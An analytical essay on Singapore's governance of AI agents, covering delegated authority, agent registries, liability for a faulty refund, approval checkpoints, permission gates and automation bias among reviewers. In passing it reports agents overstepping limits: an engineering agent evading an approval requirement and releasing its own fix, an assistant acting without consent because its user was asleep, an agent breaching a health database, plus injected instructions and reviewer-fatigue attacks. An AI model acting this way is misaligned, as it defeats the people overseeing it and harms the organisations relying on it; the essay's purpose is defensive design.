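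CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a law firm's summary of version 1.0, explains "supervising agent" as a human user or department. Version 1.5 lists a supervising agent, a human user and a department as alternatives, which suggests that a company may link one software agent to another. This is practical when one agent coordinates several specialised ones. But the coordinating agent cannot be held accountable, so the company has to continue the chain until it reaches a person. A link to a department may also be too vague. If the record lists only "finance", staff there can still pass a complaint to one another without anyone taking responsibility for it.

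IMDA recommends keeping a clear record when people delegate tasks to an agent. As a rule of thumb, they should not be able to give the agent more authority than they have. Otherwise, an employee who is not allowed to open salary records could ask an agent to open them. The authority should generally expire after a set time or when the session ends, and the agent should not be able to pass it on.

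This rule does not account for an agent's speed. Suppose a clerk may issue refunds of up to 100 dollars without approval. She might issue 60 a day, or 6,000 dollars at most. An agent with the same permissions could issue 2,000 a day, or up to 200,000 dollars. The retailer therefore needs a limit on the total as well as on each refund.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that supplies data privacy technology, sets a total of this kind for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims and the maximum for the combined bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks any action outside these terms, and a tamper-proof log records every step. After a mistake, an investigator could see who had authorised the run and on what terms. This description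 comes from Terminal 3 itself, which has a commercial interest in presenting the arrangement favourably.

IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems have gaps. Most are designed for a single individual with fixed permissions. They do not easily handle an agent that works for several people with different permissions, or that creates other agents to do part of its task.

### The debate on a national registry

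If an agent asks a retailer for a refund on a customer's behalf, the retailer cannot use another company's internal catalogue to check who sent it. On 4 November 2026 the MP Tin Pei Ling raised the problem of identifying agents in an adjournment motion, a procedure that lets an MP speak on a subject and get a reply from the government. She said that agents act on people's behalf and need to be identifiable and accountable, according to CNA's *Adjournment motion on national digital identity infrastructure for AI agents* (2026). She proposed a registry in which different parties could verify an agent's identity and what it has permission to do.

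Jasmin Lau, replying for the government, supported these aims. AsiaOne reports that she wanted agents to operate securely across platforms without creating separate "walled gardens". In her view, confidence in an agent depends on knowing who it is, what it may do and who is accountable for it. She did not commit the government to a national registry and described several smaller projects instead:

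- IMDA is working with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google on whether the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of website names, could also identify agents.
- MAS is developing a system with financial institutions and AI firms that verifies an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through, and keeps records for auditors.
- GovTech is developing its internal registry of public agencies' agents and the officers responsible for them.

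GovTech has an easier task than the operator of a national registry would, because the government can instruct its own agencies to register every agent and name an officer. A national registry would also have to deal with foreign companies, individuals who run agents on their own computers, and agents that exist for only a few minutes. People who intended to misuse an agent would have little reason to register it. The registry could still work if businesses refused unregistered agents or let them do very little.

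MAS is planning something similar for finance. On 19 November its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, announced a common "know your agent" protocol. *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026) reports that it will give financial institutions information on an agent's identity, the person it represents, its authority and mandate, and its origins and reliability. Each institution can then decide what to let the agent do. In the same speech, Chia asked who is responsible when an agent makes an incorrect transaction or exceeds its instructions. The protocol should make it easier to find the people involved, but they would still have to agree on how to share the loss.

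### Who owed what for a wrong refund

Suppose the retailer buys its refund agent from a software firm, which built it on another company's platform. To calculate each refund, the agent gets the product's price from an outside service. One Friday evening, the service's operator installs a faulty update, and the service starts returning a price of 40 dollars for a kettle that sold for 90. Over the weekend, the agent refunds 40 dollars to each of 300 customers and closes their cases. Every payment is below the retailer's 100-dollar threshold, so no employee reviews it.

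One customer complains on Monday. The retailer discovers that it still owes customers 15,000 dollars and spends another 6,000 finding the cause and correcting its records. The table shows how IMDA's guidance applies to each party.

| Party | What the guidance implies | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Whatever any contract provides | The model used the price it received |
| Platform provider | Identity and logging features, if the deployer requests them | Its logs may show what the price service returned |
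| Tooling provider | Any agreed terms on performance and security | Its update caused the error, but it may have no contract with the retailer |
| System provider | Disclosure of capabilities and data handling, and any agreed guarantee | It chose the price service and did not make the agent compare prices with receipts |
| Retailer's decision makers | Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and set up escalation | They allowed payments below 100 dollars without review |
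| Retailer's product team | Test the agent and monitor it after release | It had no alert for a sudden fall in the average refund |
| Retailer's cybersecurity team | Set baseline safeguards and look for weaknesses | There was no attack to stop |
| Retailer's staff | Report faults promptly | An employee reported Monday's complaint |

IMDA's sample controls for tools might not have prevented the error. They include strict input formats, but 40 dollars is a valid price. Comparing the price with the customer's receipt would have caught the error, but the guidance does not assign this check to any particular party. The software firm might expect the retailer to monitor the results, while the retailer might assume that the agent it bought checks its own figures.

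It is also unclear who should have warned the retailer about the update. IMDA recommends that organisations review changes that could affect connected systems, but this change took place at a company the retailer may never have heard of. The price service might have told the software firm, which might have told the retailer, but only if their contracts required it.

The retailer has to pay the missing 15,000 dollars in any case. Contract and liability law determine whether it can recover the other 6,000 from a supplier. The retailer also has to find and repay the 299 customers who did not complain. IMDA's scheme does not assign that job to anyone, so the retailer would do well to assign it before deploying the agent.

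### Whether model developers owe too little

The model developer bore little responsibility in that example, but other failures begin in the model. The engineering agent that IMDA's legal working group discussed, for example, found a way around an approval requirement. A company that only deploys such an agent usually cannot retrain the model to make this less likely. Yet IMDA's guidance for deployers states very few responsibilities for model developers, who have the most influence over how the agent reasons. It gives them no list of duties comparable to the one for product teams, and mentions them mainly as outside parties with whom a deployer may need to agree terms.

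The best argument for this approach is that the deployer controls what a misbehaving model can damage. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know that one customer has connected it to a payment system while another uses it to summarise meetings. The deployer knows how it is using the model, and can set a limit in the payment system that applies even if the model doesn't follow instructions.

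The government can also approach developers directly. After an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health database, Singapore and other countries asked major AI companies for full and immediate transparency, as Chee reports in *S'pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (2026). Senior Minister K. Shanmugam said the companies had generally expressed "an attitude of cooperation", according to CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency* (2026).

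This is a good reason to write guidance for deployers, but a weaker reason to say so little about developers. Shanmugam asked companies to share information with governments, and their cooperation is voluntary. The retailer gains no right to learn that the model in its agent tends to evade restrictions. IMDA could add a short list of what deployers should expect from model developers, such as notice of significant changes and a description of known failures. Buyers could cite the list in negotiations even if it had no legal force.

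### Whether small deployers can follow the advice

Some buyers cannot realistically negotiate. A shop with twelve employees that subscribes to a refund agent online will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms, and it cannot expect a multinational to write it a performance guarantee. Building its own agent is unrealistic, and other suppliers may offer similar terms. The shop may not employ anyone who knows what a scoped key is, and the same two people may have to do the work of all four of IMDA's groups.

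The shop needs no bargaining power to limit what it uses the agent for. It can have the agent draft replies while the owner makes the payments, or keep only a small balance in the account the agent uses for refunds. MSD presumably has far more influence over its suppliers and still restricts their agents. The shop would save less time than it hoped, but an owner who cannot find out how an agent fails has good reason not to let it spend money freely.

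Common requirements could help small deployers more than advice on contracts. The MAS guidelines apply to all financial institutions, though each can adapt its approach to the nature and scale of its AI use. A supplier that sells to banks will therefore face similar questions from many customers, and may find it easiest to build the necessary features into its standard product. Smaller institutions would then get those features without having to negotiate. A shared protocol for identifying agents could have a similar benefit if suppliers adopted it widely. IMDA's voluntary framework puts less pressure on companies that sell agents to shops, so a small retailer still depends largely on the features its supplier offers all customers.

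## Which actions need human approval

The retailer still has to decide which of the refund agent's actions need human approval, whatever features its supplier offers. IMDA recommends requiring approval at significant checkpoints, especially before sensitive actions.

### What a checkpoint does

A significant checkpoint is a point at which an agent must stop until a human approves. For a refund of 400 dollars, for example, the agent would investigate the complaint and prepare the payment, but the payment would go out only after a clerk had reviewed the case and approved it.

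If staff reviewed every step instead, the clerk would also have to approve opening the order record and looking up the returns policy. If the retailer relied on audits, the agent would pay the refund at once, and the clerk might see the case a week later. She could then improve the agent's instructions but might not be able to recover the money. If the retailer banned the agent from paying refunds, the payment tool would reject the refund even if the clerk wanted to approve it, and a member of staff would have to make the payment.

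A checkpoint is worth having when the agent can do useful work on a task and a person can tell a good proposal from a bad one. If nobody at the retailer could judge the proposal, banning the agent from the task would be safer. If mistakes are easy to correct, an audit may be enough. A message saying that the agent will pay in ten minutes unless someone objects is not a checkpoint, because the payment goes through even if nobody reads it.

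### The four triggers

IMDA suggests four kinds of trigger for a checkpoint:

- **High-stakes actions and decisions**, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in a high-risk field like healthcare or law, or doing something that may create liability.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments.
- **Outlier or atypical behaviour**, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work, or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
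- **Limits set by the user**, who might want to approve any purchase above a certain amount.

IMDA had already given high-stakes and irreversible actions as examples in version 1.0. A deployer can list many of these before release because they are recognisable types of action. Atypical behaviour is harder to specify. To flag a long delivery route, the software needs data on how long routes usually are, and a new agent has no history to compare against. This trigger also misses errors that the agent makes every time, such as a refund agent underpaying every customer from its first day, because those errors are typical of the agent.

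User limits account for differences in how much risk people accept. IMDA describes them as going beyond the organisation's boundaries, which suggests that a user can add checkpoints but not remove the organisation's.

Read literally, the irreversible category would cover almost everything the refund agent does, since it emails every customer and ends most cases with a payment. IMDA is unlikely to intend this, because it says only that checkpoints "can include" these actions, and at one of its four levels of human involvement, people approve only payments above a set amount. But it does not explain how small an irreversible action must be to go ahead without review, and neither did the ministry when it gave Parliament similar advice in May.

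The retailer therefore has to consider stakes and reversibility together. It may never recover a mistaken refund of five dollars, but the loss is too small to justify a review. A change to a customer's bank details is easy to undo in the database, but a person should approve it first because the next payment could go to a stranger.

Deciding which actions are high-stakes also takes some interpretation, because an earlier decision can matter more than the final one. In recruitment, most applicants are rejected before the final choice. X0PA, a recruitment software company in one of IMDA's case studies, keeps human checkpoints at both shortlisting and final selection.

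### Sorting tasks by risk

Dayos, the automation company whose agent resets passwords, scored every type of IT ticket before the agent went live. The scores were based on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review it at each step. Dayos used the scores to place each type in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | Who acts |
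|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | The agent, once the user confirms its proposal |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to accounting categories, failed connections between systems | The agent, after a qualified engineer approves its diagnosis and proposed fix |
| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Releases of live software, security changes, changes to permissions | People only |

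Only Tier 2 has a significant checkpoint in IMDA's sense. In Tier 1, the person who asked for help confirms the action, and no engineer is involved. The agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for each action, and a designated reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. Dayos bans Tier 3 actions but says it will reconsider the ban for specific actions as safeguards improve.

Mistaken password resets may do lasting damage, although Dayos argues that errors in Tier 1 do not because every action is reversible. An impostor who asks for a colleague's password to be reset will also confirm the agent's proposal. An engineer can reset the password again after the audit, but cannot retrieve the files that the impostor copied in the meantime.

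Sorting actions by type also treats an intern's password the same as the finance director's. Dayos does not explain how its third question affected the result, since it describes the tiers only by severity and reversibility. If a dangerous action is too fast or too complex for a person to review, that should count as a reason to ban it rather than allow it.

### Permissions that outlast one approval

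CodeBuddy, a coding agent that Tencent Cloud developed and its engineers use, asks for approval depending on the type of action. It can read files and list folders without asking. It needs approval to edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and make network requests. Approval to edit a file lasts until the end of the session, while approval for a shell command is permanent for that project or command. For external tools, CodeBuddy follows rules that allow the tool, forbid it or require the agent to ask, and it checks whether a newly connected tool server is trustworthy.

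Permission lasts longer for shell commands than for edits, even though a single command can delete an entire folder. This is probably for convenience, since engineers run the same test commands many times a day and Tencent says it wants meaningful oversight without tiring the user. The risk is that the agent uses a command in a different situation from the one in which the engineer approved it.

Tencent deals with this partly by monitoring commands as the agent proposes them. In its example, a developer has permanently allowed a command that downloads a page of documentation. The agent later proposes a command that downloads the page but also writes an unexpected file. CodeBuddy can prompt the developer to approve the new command despite the earlier permission. This safeguard works only if the monitor flags the command as suspicious, so a harmful command that looked routine would run under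 the earlier permission.

Users and organisations can also change the default settings for each project. Tencent suggests that a prototype with no access to live systems may justify looser rules for routine edits, while a project with passwords or customer data needs stricter ones. A company that lets engineers relax their own settings would be wise to limit how far they can go.

The Singapore government gives consumers more cautious advice in its November advisory on personal AI agents, which recommends one-time approval over options such as "always allow", according to AsiaOne's *Thinking of using a personal AI agent?* (2026). It also suggests starting with read-only access where possible and regularly checking the agent's activity history. Someone whose agent can read their email and spend their money may have no monitor like Tencent's to catch misuse of a permission they gave earlier.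 Permanent approval is easier to defend for narrow, frequent actions that can do little damage, such as running software tests.

### Review at decision points

OCBC places its reviews at stages of a process. Its private banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, has to establish how clients acquired their wealth, a standard check against money laundering. Relationship managers and compliance staff write a memo on each client from documents such as tax submissions, annual reports, property papers and dividend statements. The bank's AI agents now extract the information, draft the memo and check it against internal guidelines and benchmarks.

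The agents start only when a set workflow triggers them, and they have no authority to make decisions. People review the work at critical decision points, including after the agents assess the income and financial documents. Designated reviewers then validate and approve the result.

The earlier review makes mistakes easier to find because it happens before the agent writes the memo. For example, an agent might misread a dividend of 80,000 dollars as 800,000. The memo would then give a plausible explanation of the client's wealth, and someone reading only the memo might see nothing wrong. Someone comparing the extracted figures with the dividend statement would be more likely to notice the extra zero.

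OCBC says it aims for more consistent and complete analysis and less manual work, but it reports no results, and neither does Tencent for CodeBuddy. Dayos reports that it replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but those figures concern the cost of the software. None of the three gives an error rate for its approvals, such as how often reviewers passed a proposal that turned out to be wrong. The cases are therefore good evidence that companies can build checkpoints, but not that these companies put them in the right places. To show that it did, Dayos would need to publish how many Tier 2 fixes its engineers rejected, how many approved fixes failed, and how many mistakes its audits found in Tier 1.

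### How much review the retailer can afford

The number of checkpoints also depends on staff time. Suppose the retailer has a second agent, which manages its warehouse stock and takes 2,000 actions a day. Of these, 1,700 only look something up. The other 300 change something, and 50 of those are irreversible, such as placing an order with a supplier. If a person needs 30 seconds to review an action, the retailer has these options:

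| What staff approve | Actions reviewed | Time per day | What goes ahead without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 2,000 | 16.7 hours | Nothing |
| Every change | 300 | 2.5 hours | 1,700 look-ups |
| Irreversible changes only | 50 | 25 minutes | 1,700 look-ups and 250 reversible changes |

Reviewing every action would take more than two full-time employees, who would spend most of their day approving look-ups. Some look-ups are risky, since the agent might open personnel records it has no reason to see, or misread a figure and rely on it later. But limiting the agent's access addresses the first risk with less effort than human review, and a reviewer who approves a look-up in advance cannot know whether the agent will misread the result.

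The choice between 300 approvals and 50 is closer, and depends on how often the agent is wrong and how long its mistakes take to fix. If one reversible change in a hundred is wrong, staff who approve only irreversible actions will let through two or three bad changes a day. Reviewing all 250 reversible changes would take about two hours, so even reviewers who caught every mistake would spend around 50 minutes per mistake. The review is worthwhile only if the average mistake takes more than 50 minutes of work to fix. Otherwise the retailer would do better to audit a sample, since even a reversible mistake remains in place until someone notices it.

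Thirty seconds is probably too short to review the irreversible actions. An order for hundreds of kettles might take five minutes to check properly. At that rate, the 50 reviews would take just over four hours, longer than a 30-second look at all 300 changes.

Another way to save time is to make fewer actions risky. GovTech found that approvals put a heavy mental load on people using its coding agents. It now lets them run the agents in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where an agent can run some commands without constantly asking for approval.

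### Putting the rule in the system

IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) favours system-level controls over written instructions where possible, particularly for high-stakes and irreversible actions. For example, a deployer can set the payment system to block payments without approval, rather than tell the agent in writing to ask before it pays. OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant, can follow a written instruction about when to ask, but IMDA warns that it may bypass or "forget" one.

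This can happen because a language model's next step depends on all the text it has read, including its instructions, the user's request, any documents it has opened and a record of its own earlier steps. An early instruction may lose influence during a long task, and an attacker can hide a contrary instruction in an email or web page. In the legal working group's example, Alice's assistant still had its instruction to consult her, but it reasoned that she was asleep and went ahead.

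A permission gate avoids these problems because it runs outside the agent. For the refund agent, it might work like this:

1. The agent sends the payment tool a request to refund 400 dollars.
2. The gate compares the amount with the 100-dollar limit and holds the payment.
3. A clerk receives the request, signs in with her own account and makes a decision.
4. If she approves, the gate releases 400 dollars to the named customer, and nothing else.

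An approval gate will hold a payment over the limit even if the agent misinterprets the limit or has no information about it, as long as the agent cannot change the gate. IMDA recommends keeping critical safeguards, such as the switch that shuts the agent down, in a separate part of the system that the agent cannot access or modify. The same precaution makes sense for approval limits, since an agent that could edit its limit could raise it to avoid needing approval.

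The approval checkpoint also has to verify who is approving. IMDA notes that OpenClaw, once connected to a shared chat channel, may take instructions from anyone in it. If a "yes" in the chat counted as approval, any member of the channel could approve a payment.

Two weeks after IMDA, the Cyber Security Agency (CSA) gave organisations similar advice in its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026). CSA asks them to require human approval for financial transactions, running code in live systems, deleting critical data and sending external communications. It is less firm with individuals, telling them that system-level controls can "potentially" require this approval. Many individuals could not set up such controls, but they can leave their bank's payment confirmation switched on.

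Financial companies and MAS have developed a more detailed design called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that software verifies the agent's identity and checks each proposed action against the institution's rules. The software can then deny the action, escalate it, execute it automatically or "observe" it. Observed actions go ahead, but the software flags them for monitoring, according to Fintech News Singapore. Only escalated actions therefore have to wait for a person.

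An institution can build SAFR into an agent or install a gateway that intercepts an existing agent's requests to other systems. The gateway would suit companies that buy agents they cannot modify. Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that SAFR is not regulatory guidance and does not set out what MAS expects of the firms it supervises. MSD is building a comparable layer and plans to have it in place before it enables higher levels of autonomy for its agents.

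Gates work best when the software can identify the action. A request to a payment tool includes an amount and a recipient, but a computer use agent, which operates a screen as a person would, may produce only a mouse click at a certain position. The software may then be unable to detect that the click confirms a payment of 400 dollars. In that case the retailer could set the limit in the payment system itself, or not give the agent the login. IMDA also accepts that fixed rules are a poor fit for some risks, such as harmful content, and that a model may detect these better. The trigger for atypical behaviour will often need a model too.

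Deployers should also test the approval checkpoint before relying on it. In IMDA's example, a tester asks OpenClaw to "clean up the folder". The agent should pause, show what it plans to delete and wait for approval. IMDA also recommends testing this in long, multi-step tasks and checking what the agent does after a person refuses approval.

### When no reviewer can be reached

IMDA recommends refusing an action by default if it needs approval and reviewers are unreachable, or if the agent tries something new for which the organisation has no approval policy.

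An agent that gets no reply to an approval request should keep waiting, mainly because waiting usually does less harm than a mistake. If a retailer's finance clerk is away on Saturday, a customer who is owed 400 dollars has to wait until Monday, and the retailer can apologise and pay. If the agent sends the money to the wrong account without approval, the retailer may never get it back. A reviewer's silence also doesn't show that she approves. She might be asleep or busy, or the message might not have arrived. If silence counted as approval, a fraudster could get claims approved by submitting them at night.

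The rule for new actions is useful because no list of checkpoints is complete. For example, the refund agent might find it can issue store vouchers, which nobody considered when setting the 100-dollar limit on payments. Without a default refusal, it could issue vouchers of any value.

Refusing to act without approval sometimes does more harm than acting. A retailer's security agent might see an intruder copying customer records at three in the morning, with nobody awake to approve disconnecting the server. The retailer should decide in advance that the agent may disconnect a server in such a case, since staff can easily reconnect it, and should have a backup reviewer on call. The agent should not decide for itself when it can act without approval.

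A refusal can also leave a task half finished. If the refund agent emails the customer that the money is on its way before asking to make the payment, and the request is refused, the customer has been promised money that won't arrive. The checkpoint should come before the first step that depends on approval. Approval requests should also expire, because an order that made sense on Friday may be wrong by Monday if a delivery arrived over the weekend.

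Finally, after a refusal, an agent may try to reach its goal another way, as the engineering agent did when it released its own bug fix. The refusal therefore has to cover every way the agent could produce the same result, including through other tools and accounts.

### Payments that stay below the limit

Even an approval gate that works perfectly can enforce a rule that fails its purpose. Suppose a customer returns a coffee machine that cost 450 dollars, and the agent makes five refunds of 90 dollars each. Every refund is below the 100-dollar limit, so no clerk reviews them. The agent may have split the refund without intending to avoid review, because the customer asked for instalments or because it retried a failed payment and smaller sums went through.

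None of the five payments is high-stakes on its own. All of them are irreversible, but the retailer has already exempted small payments. The trigger for atypical behaviour might catch the pattern if the software counts payments per order instead of checking each one separately.

The obvious fix is to apply the limit to the total refunded on an order, but someone could still spread claims over five orders. A limit per customer would catch that but miss a fraudster with five accounts. It would also make loyal customers who return several items go through the clerk for no good reason. Limiting each additional total catches another pattern but gives reviewers more work.

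A daily cap on total refunds, by contrast, limits the loss even if nobody recognises the pattern. Terminal 3 caps its monthly payroll transfer in the same way. The retailer could use a limit per order to decide which cases the clerk sees, and a daily cap to stop the agent if something unforeseen goes wrong. It would have to set the cap well above a busy day's refunds so that honest customers don't have to wait for their money every January.

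### A meeting that guests already know about

IMDA's example of an easily reversible action is scheduling a meeting, because an agent that makes a mistake can reschedule it. IMDA contrasts this with sending emails to people outside the organisation. The two often happen together, because many calendar programs email the guests whenever someone moves a meeting.

For instance, an agent mistakenly moves a meeting with suppliers from Tuesday to Thursday, and the calendar notifies six guests. One of them books a flight. An hour later, an employee notices the error and moves the meeting back. The calendar is now correct, but the guest has paid for a ticket she cannot use and may trust the next invitation less.

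Whether an action can be reversed therefore depends on what other people have done in response, and so on how much time has passed. IMDA partly recognises this, saying that changes may be hard to reverse if they trigger further obligations, such as a contract or a sale. The guest's flight is not the retailer's obligation, but it is still a cost of the mistake.

The best place for a checkpoint is probably just before the notification. The agent could rearrange the calendar freely while the meeting is a draft, then stop for approval before messaging anyone outside the company. It could move internal meetings without asking, since colleagues can usually sort out a mistake among themselves. If this still required too many approvals, a ten-minute delay before each notification would give employees some chance to catch an error, though without the protection of a real checkpoint.

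### A careful approval of a wrong order

IMDA warns that a mistake in one step can grow in later steps, as when an agent invents a stock figure and then orders too much or too little. The retailer's stock agent could make the same mistake in a way that even a well-placed checkpoint would not catch.

A retailer has 400 kettles in its warehouse and sells about 100 a week. One morning its AI agent wrongly records the stock as 40. Staff can easily correct the record, so the change needs no approval. That afternoon the agent proposes an order for 500 kettles. The order is expensive and irreversible, so a buyer must review it. She sees 40 kettles in stock, weekly sales of 100 and a normal price from the usual supplier. The order is reasonable on those figures, so she approves it. The retailer ends up with about 900 kettles, enough for nine weeks.

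The checkpoint was in the right place and the buyer did her job, but she could only compare the order with the records, which were wrong. To catch the error, she would have needed the approval request to show that the figure of 40 came from the agent and not from a count of the shelves.

If every change to the stock records required approval, a person would see the false figure earlier. But this would take 2.5 hours a day, and the reviewer would catch the error only by comparing the new figure with the old one or going to the warehouse. An automatic check would take less time. The stock system already records how many kettles the retailer has sold and received, so it could hold any change that doesn't match those numbers. A fall from 400 to 40 on a morning with a dozen sales would then be held until somebody had counted the kettles, and the agent would not have based an order on the false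 figure.

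## Why human approval can become empty

The buyer who approved the order for 500 kettles judged it sensibly, but a false stock figure misled her. Approval can also fail when the figures are correct and the warning sign is on the screen, because the reviewer approves the request without properly assessing it. IMDA attributes this mainly to automation bias, or over-trust in a system that has been reliable. It also warns that reviewers are prone to alert fatigue, that human-like design may influence them, and that some lack the expertise to evaluate what an agent does.

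### Five reasons for one wrong approval

Suppose the refund agent asks a clerk to approve this payment:

| Field | What the clerk sees |
|---|---|
| Refund | 480 dollars |
| Item | Coffee machine, delivered nine days ago |
| Reason | Arrived broken; photograph attached |
| Pay to | Bank account ending 2207, added this morning |
| Agent's assessment | Valid claim, 96% confidence |

Suppose a fraudster has broken into a customer's account and replaced the bank details. The date on the new bank account is the clue that the clerk should hold the refund, but five different clerks might approve it anyway.

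A clerk with automation bias notices the new account but assumes the agent has checked it, because the agent's last 600 refunds were correct. She might catch the fraud if she had to form her own view before seeing the agent's assessment.

Alert fatigue is a loss of attention caused by too many requests. A clerk reviewing his 140th refund of the day may skim past the line about the bank account even if he distrusts the agent, so the remedy is to send him fewer requests.

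Rubber-stamping means approving a request without judging it, whatever the cause. Automation bias and fatigue can both lead to it, but so can a manager who measures clerks by how fast they clear the queue. A clerk measured this way may be well rested and suspicious of the agent, and still approve every request without judging it. In that case, the manager needs to set different targets.

Approval can be empty when the reviewer lacks the knowledge to spot a problem. A temporary clerk may read every line carefully but not know that newly added bank details are a common sign of fraud. He needs training, or a more experienced colleague should take the case. IMDA gives the example of someone who "vibe codes", or has an agent write software from plain-language requests, and cannot tell whether the code is robust. Even experts can lack the relevant knowledge. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*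 (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites experienced developers who over-rely on an agent when it writes in a programming language that is new to them.

Human-like design makes a request harder to refuse by appealing to the approver's manners and sympathy. Suppose the retailer has named its agent Maya, and the request reads: "I've been through everything with Mrs Lim and she's very upset. Are you happy for me to pay her today?" The clerk has doubts about the account but feels that refusing would be unkind to Mrs Lim and rude to Maya, a pressure that plainer wording would remove.

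A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another. Halving the number of requests would not help the temporary clerk, and a course on fraud would not slow down a clerk whose manager rewards speed. The retailer might not be able to tell from its records which problem it has, because all five clerks' decisions appear there as the same approved refund.

Sometimes an approval request doesn't give the user enough information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling people's files and found 105 in which user review was part of the problem. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the command will do whatever the script contains, so even an attentive expert could not judge the request without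 opening the script.

### The reasoning behind the warning

Put step by step, IMDA's concern about increasingly capable agents comes to roughly this:

1. An agent that performs reliably earns its reviewers' trust.
2. Reviewers who trust an agent check its work less carefully.
3. Agents act fast and often, so reviewers see many requests, nearly all of them harmless.
4. Therefore a rare but serious error is likely to reach a reviewer who is paying little attention.

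Suppose a clerk reviews 100 refund requests a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, so she sees a bad one about once every two working weeks. If she approved everything unread, she would still be right 99.9% of the time, and on most days nothing would happen to make her more careful. Light checking might be reasonable if each mistake cost 120 dollars, but not if the one bad request could empty the company's account.

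Researchers have tested some of these steps better than others. Experiments since the 1990s support the link between trust and weaker checking, and data from coding agents show how many requests users face. A good record plausibly builds trust, but recent experiments with language models rarely test this, because participants use the system for minutes rather than months. The conclusion is still largely a prediction, because no published study appears to have followed the reviewers of a reliable business agent over months and recorded which serious errors they caught.

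The argument also treats serious errors as accidents, but an attacker could choose when they happen. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that wear reviewers down with requests or show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. For example, a fraudster might file 50 genuine-looking claims for small sums before the 480-dollar one.

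### Evidence from cockpits and clinics

Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task that involved watching gauges and responding to events. Some students had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it. Mosier and her colleagues also found both kinds of error among professional pilots.

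The researchers called the two kinds of error omission and commission. Approving the 480-dollar refund would be an error of commission. If the agent never flagged the case and the clerk didn't check it, relying on the agent to flag anything suspicious, that would be an error of omission. Approval checkpoints guard only against harm that the agent or the software flags for someone.

*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes psychologists who concluded that automated cues seem to make people less likely to look for other information. It also describes a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted the machine's wrong diagnosis of a heart rhythm disorder in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

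In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They distinguished complacency, in which people rely on automation and monitor it too little, from automation bias, in which they adopt its advice without checking. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they argued that both depend on how people allocate attention. Complacency appeared mainly when people had other tasks at the same time, and both problems affected experts as well as novices. The line between automation bias and alert fatigue is therefore less sharp than the five clerks suggest, since a clerk may pay too little attention either because she trusts the system and attends to other things or because she is tired and has less attention to give.

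In an earlier experiment, by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh in 1993, participants whose automated system had a constant level of reliability missed far more of its failures than those whose system alternated between good and bad periods. Apparently the bad periods kept people watching.

A mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues shows how far experience helps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, explains that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

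| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists did best but still misread more than half of the mammograms. However, every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, and the experiment does not show how much this affected the results. A real product that was wrong in 12 out of 40 cases would also probably lose its users' trust fairly soon.

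### Experiments with language models

The most direct test on professionals using a language model is a randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Between June and August 2025, 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other half could consult recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors in three cases. Using the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

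Doctors given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The effect on the three altered cases may well have been larger, because the doctors given flawed recommendations received good advice on the other three.

The trial shows that bad advice leads to worse diagnoses than good advice, even among doctors trained to be critical. It doesn't show that the doctors would have done better alone, because no group worked without the model. Some of the gap may reflect the benefit of good advice, which the second group did not get.

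*Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Shaw and Nave of Wharton, an American business school, includes the missing comparison. The researchers gave people reasoning puzzles that tend to prompt a quick wrong answer, and let some of them consult a chatbot secretly set to answer either correctly or wrongly. Correct answers raised participants' accuracy 25 points above that of people working alone, and wrong answers lowered it 15 points below, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in an experiment with 359 people, participants followed the chatbot 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong, so they were only slightly able to tell good answers from bad ones.

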